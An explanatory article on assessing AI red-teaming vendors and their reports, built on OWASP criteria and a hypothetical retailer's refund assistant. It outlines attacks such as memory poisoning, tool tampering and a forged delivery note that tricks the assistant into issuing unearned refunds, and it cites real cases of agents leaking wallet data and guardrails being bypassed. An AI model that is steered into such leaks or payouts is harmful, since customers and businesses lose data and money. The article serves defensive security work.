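For a simple system, an evaluator should be able to hold long adversarial conversations, pose as different kinds of user, attack the search component and repeat its attempts. For an advanced system, it should also be able to tamper with tool calls, plant instructions in an agent's memory, and try to get an agent with ordinary user rights to use administrator tools. These tests have to track what the system remembers between sessions, according to Help Net Security.

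The refund assistant looks simple, but it can pay out money, so the retailer needs a vendor that can test advanced systems. usd's *OWASP “Vendor Evaluation Criteria for AI Red Teaming Providers & Tooling v1.0”* (2026), a commentary by a German testing firm, calls OWASP's division between simple and advanced systems too broad, because even a supposedly simple chatbot can handle sensitive data or trigger actions. OWASP already counts a chatbot that calls tools as advanced, so the objection is stronger for data than for actions. A chatbot that only answers questions about patients' medical records would count as simple under the guide, but a leak could still do serious harm.

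According to the guide, a strong vendor runs multi-turn attacks that others can reproduce, writes custom tests that find something new, has a person check every serious finding, and explains in its reports what each failure would cost the business. Warning signs include stock jailbreaks passed off as original work, promises of one-click testing or complete coverage, and tests that check what the model writes but not what its tools do.

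A retailer should be careful about demanding new findings. A well-built assistant may have no unusual flaws, and a firm that feels obliged to find one may present a trivial oddity as a discovery. It is safer to ask for a redacted report from an earlier job and check whether the tests suited that product.

### Metrics, scores and data

OWASP wants vendors to report measurements tied to specific risks. For simple systems, these include how often jailbreaks succeed, attacks get past the filters and the system invents facts, as well as how serious its leaks are. For advanced systems, they include how often the system uses a tool wrongly or unsafely, and how often one agent's corrupted output affects another. For the refund assistant, the most useful measurement would be the rate of unsafe tool calls, meaning how often it requests refunds for customers who aren't entitled to them.

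The guide warns against scores from vendors that don't explain how they calculated severity or how others could reproduce the result. It also recommends logs detailed enough to replay an attack step by step. A replay shows what happened once, so the retailer also needs the reproduction rate.

A low risk score can hide flaws, as an example in Palo Alto Networks' *Beyond Jailbreaks* shows. An agent tested with a standard library of attacks scored 11 out of 100, which was rated low risk. Attacks meant to produce unsafe content all failed. But testers who steered the conversation got the agent to hand over users' wallet IDs, account balances and transaction histories. Palo Alto Networks chose this example, and it sells the kind of tailored testing that found the flaw. Even so, a buyer who saw the detailed results of the standard scan would have had good reason to question the low rating, because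 every attempt to extract the system prompt had worked and about 20% of prompt injections had succeeded.

Buyers should also expect specific answers about how the vendor handles data. OWASP's criteria cover how long the vendor keeps prompts and replies, who can read them, how it separates them from other clients' data, and whether it passes them to another company's model. For example, if a testing firm uses another company's model to judge attacks on the refund assistant, customers' names and addresses in the logs may go to a company the retailer has never dealt with.

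With short retention periods, nobody can recheck a finding once the firm has deleted the evidence. Testing with fictional customers largely solves this, since the firm can keep the logs without endangering anyone's privacy.

### Who is behind the criteria?

OWASP's page for the guide credits its GenAI Security Project and names no individual authors. OWASP's *Red Teaming & Evaluation* page lists Sonu Kumar and Jason Ross as leaders of the project's work on the subject. Ross tests AI products for the software company Salesforce, according to his CyberRisk Alliance speaker profile.

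Companies that sell testing also support the project. In March 2026, a month after the guide came out, OWASP announced sponsors including Straiker, which sells red teaming for agents, and Fujitsu, which said it uses the project's material to develop its own LLM vulnerability scanner. On its *Become A Sponsor* page, OWASP offers to put sponsors' logos on every document the project produces. It says that some of the money supports research on LLM red teaming and that sponsorship doesn't affect how the project is run.

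Another sponsor, the vendor NeuralTrust (2026), helped write the project's *GenAI Red Teaming Manual*, a draft testing guide whose appendix features a jailbreak technique that NeuralTrust developed. A buyer who takes interview questions from the manual may therefore favour a firm that knows this technique without realising that it came from a vendor.

None of this shows that vendors skewed the criteria in their own favour. usd complains that the guide gives automated tools too much prominence and neglects the websites, apps and infrastructure around the model. Sponsors that sell tools would benefit from the emphasis on tools, but usd sells human testing and has the opposite interest.

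OWASP's *Conflict of Interest* (2024) policy requires everyone who takes part in its activities to declare conflicts and step away from related decisions. But its detailed procedures mostly concern directors, officers, certain committee members and employees with a financial interest in OWASP's own dealings. They don't clearly cover a volunteer who works for a scanning company and argues for a criterion that favours scanners.

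OWASP's summary of the criteria and the accounts by Help Net Security and usd don't mention conflicts of interest among the vendors. A buyer should add questions about these conflicts.

### Questions before signing

| Subject | What the retailer can ask | A good answer |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Which inputs and tools will you attack, and which will you leave out? | Chat, delivery notes, help documents and the refund tool, but not photographs |
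| Access | What do you need from us, and what will you miss without it? | The system prompt, tool permissions and logs; without logs, the firm can't tell a promised refund from a paid one |
| Tailoring | What would you try here that you wouldn't try on a bank's chatbot? | An attack on the returns process that the retailer hadn't suggested |
| Staff | Who will do the work, and for how many hours? | Names, relevant experience and hours for each person |
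| Ties | Do you, your owners or your testers' relatives earn money from us, our suppliers or anything you might recommend? | A written list that includes sales commissions |
| Publication | What can we change in the report, and what can you say if we misquote it? | The retailer can correct facts and withhold attack texts, but can't change ratings; the firm can correct misleading quotations |
| Retesting | What do we get after we fix the flaws? | A retest with old and new attacks, and copies of the successful ones |
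| Data | Who will process our data, and when will you delete it? | A named list of companies and a date |

The tailoring question is probably the hardest to answer with a rehearsed sales pitch. CSET compares tailoring a test to testing a bank's security. Lockpicks are useful for testing the doors, but they would look suspicious on someone trying to talk their way past the staff. CSET argues that a bank that chooses the tools has already decided which weaknesses the team can look for. Similarly, a firm whose software can only send chat messages will never plant a forged record in a delivery note.

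A firm that plans to reuse last year's attacks should also explain how it will adapt them. The success rate rose sharply when the US government's AI testing centre at NIST developed new attacks for an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model.

For the question about relatives, the retailer can use the definition of family in OWASP's conflict policy, which includes siblings, in-laws and financially dependent household members. That definition would cover the evaluator in Bak-Coleman's example, who gives his shares to his sister.

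Copies of the successful attacks are worth asking for because the retailer can rerun them after every update. The *GenAI Red Teaming Manual* also pairs each confirmed attack with a way to detect it in future. For the forged delivery note, that could be an alarm that goes off when the model requests a refund but the warehouse has no record of a return.

### Questions on reading the report

Once the report arrives, the retailer can check it with five questions:

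1. Which version and configuration did the testers attack, and is it the one that customers use now?
2. What did they leave out, and who decided to leave it out?
3. How many times did they try each attack, and did they revise it when it failed?
4. Who or what decided whether an attack had worked?
5. Who saw the drafts, and what changed as a result?

The reason for a gap can matter as much as the gap itself. If the testers skipped photographs because they ran out of time, the retailer can pay for another two days. If the retailer's developers refused to provide the logs, the retailer should ask them why, and an insurer reading the report should be more worried than if the testers had only run out of time.

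Changes to drafts are normal, because clients notice mistakes. A good report might record that the retailer's security manager read a draft on 3 March, that the testers then corrected two order numbers, and that no severity ratings changed. If a rating did change, the report should give the old rating and a more specific reason than "following discussions with the client". A reader can accept, for example, that the testers lowered a finding from high to medium because the retailer showed them a second control that limits the loss.

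### Two reports on the refund assistant

Suppose two firms test the refund assistant before its launch. One delivers a two-page scorecard, and the other delivers a longer report on its findings, including the forged delivery note from the earlier example.

| | Scorecard | Findings report |
|---|---|---|
| Headline | 96 out of 100, "low risk" | Three findings: one high and fixed, one medium and open, one low and open |
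| System tested | "Customer chatbot" | Copy of the production system, with the model version, prompt, permissions and filters listed |
| Attempts | 5,000 attacks, of which 20 succeeded (0.4%) | 50 to 100 conversations for the main attack, fewer for others |
| Judge | "Proprietary AI engine" | Payment records for refunds; a person for written replies |
| Most serious result | Not described | A forged return record earned refunds in 14 of 50 conversations before the fix and none of 100 after it |
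| Other results | "Full OWASP Top 10 coverage" | The assistant promised refunds that it didn't pay in 19 of 100 conversations after the fix, and revealed its approval rules in 36 of 40 |
| Gaps | None listed | Photographs, and delivery notes in languages other than English |

At first sight the scorecard is more reassuring, and its 5,000 attacks look more thorough. But the retailer can't tell what the 20 successful attacks did. They may have produced 20 rude replies or 20 undeserved refunds. Nor can it tell how the firm divided its attempts. If 4,960 of the attacks were chat messages that all failed, and the other 40 were forged delivery notes of which half worked, the overall rate would still be

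20 ÷ 5,000 = 0.4%.

The rate for delivery notes would be 50%, and a fraudster would obviously use the delivery notes.

The findings report supports launching with conditions. The refund tool now checks the warehouse's records, which closes the most serious flaw. The open finding about false promises is a reason to change the assistant so that it announces a refund only after the payment service confirms it. The retailer could accept the finding about approval rules, since a customer who knows them still can't get past the warehouse check.

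The stated gaps also help with the decision. Delivery notes in other languages matter little for refund fraud, because the code checks the same warehouse record whatever language the customer uses. Photographs matter more, because claims about faulty goods now go to staff, and a doctored picture might convince them. The retailer could launch without photo uploads and switch them on after another test.

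If the retest had produced even one undeserved refund, the same report would have supported a delay. The scorecard doesn't give the retailer a basis for either decision. Even if the score rose from 96 to 97 after an update, the retailer wouldn't know whether the update had fixed the flaw that mattered.

The firm that produced the scorecard may still have done useful work. If it handed over logs of 2,000 varied delivery notes, none of which led to a refund, they would be better evidence about delivery notes than the other firm's 100 conversations. The retailer should therefore ask for the 20 successful attacks and a breakdown of the rest before it dismisses the result, and count a failure to supply them against the firm.

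A careless firm can invent details or copy them from another job, so a detailed report may still be dishonest. To check it, one of the retailer's developers can follow the steps of a finding on the test copy. The retailer can also count the conversations in the system's logs, which should roughly match the number the testers claim to have held.

Readers can also create bad incentives. A business customer that compares two suppliers and rejects the one with more findings encourages both to buy scorecards next time. Some companies disclose bad results anyway. Milliman published a summary of DeepKeep's security tests on one of Milliman's agents, in which the testers could bypass a guardrail in almost all cases. As a consulting firm, Milliman can present this candour as expertise more easily than a shoe retailer could.

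### Checking a summary or certificate

An insurer or business customer that sees only a summary page or a website badge can still check the product name, date and scope. If the certificate covers "customer support software" and the supplier added a refund tool two months after the test, the certificate is no evidence that the tool is secure. The supplier's release notes may show whether the model has changed since the test. Either can also ask the evaluator whether the document is genuine and still valid.

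A general security certificate may not cover risks specific to AI. In its guidelines for auditing providers of AI applications, the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, tells auditors to check whether the scope of a SOC 2 report or ISO 27001 certificate included these risks, and to look for records of red teaming or penetration tests. If the supplier has a certificate but no such records, a customer should assume that nobody has tested the chatbot by attacking it.

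A buyer can look up who owns the evaluator, what products it sells, and whether it also arranges the insurance that goes with its certificate. A listing in OWASP's directory of AI security products is weak evidence of quality. Vendors can submit their own products through an online form, as OWASP (2026) invited them to do in February, and OWASP states in the directory that a listing isn't an endorsement.

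The most useful thing to request is a one-page letter from the evaluator, sent directly to the reader. It could state the version tested, the dates, which tools were switched on, how many serious findings were still open, and whether the client had removed anything from the report. The evaluator can give these details without revealing how to forge a delivery note. Similarly, in an article summarised by UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, Canada's AI Safety Institute asks evaluators to state their aims and methods clearly and withhold only sensitive details, such as jailbreaks that others could misuse.

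A supplier may refuse because its contract with the evaluator forbids such letters, so a refusal is only weak evidence of a bad result. Without the information, the customer could treat the assistant as untested, letting it answer questions about opening hours but keeping it away from payments and customer records until someone supplies better evidence.
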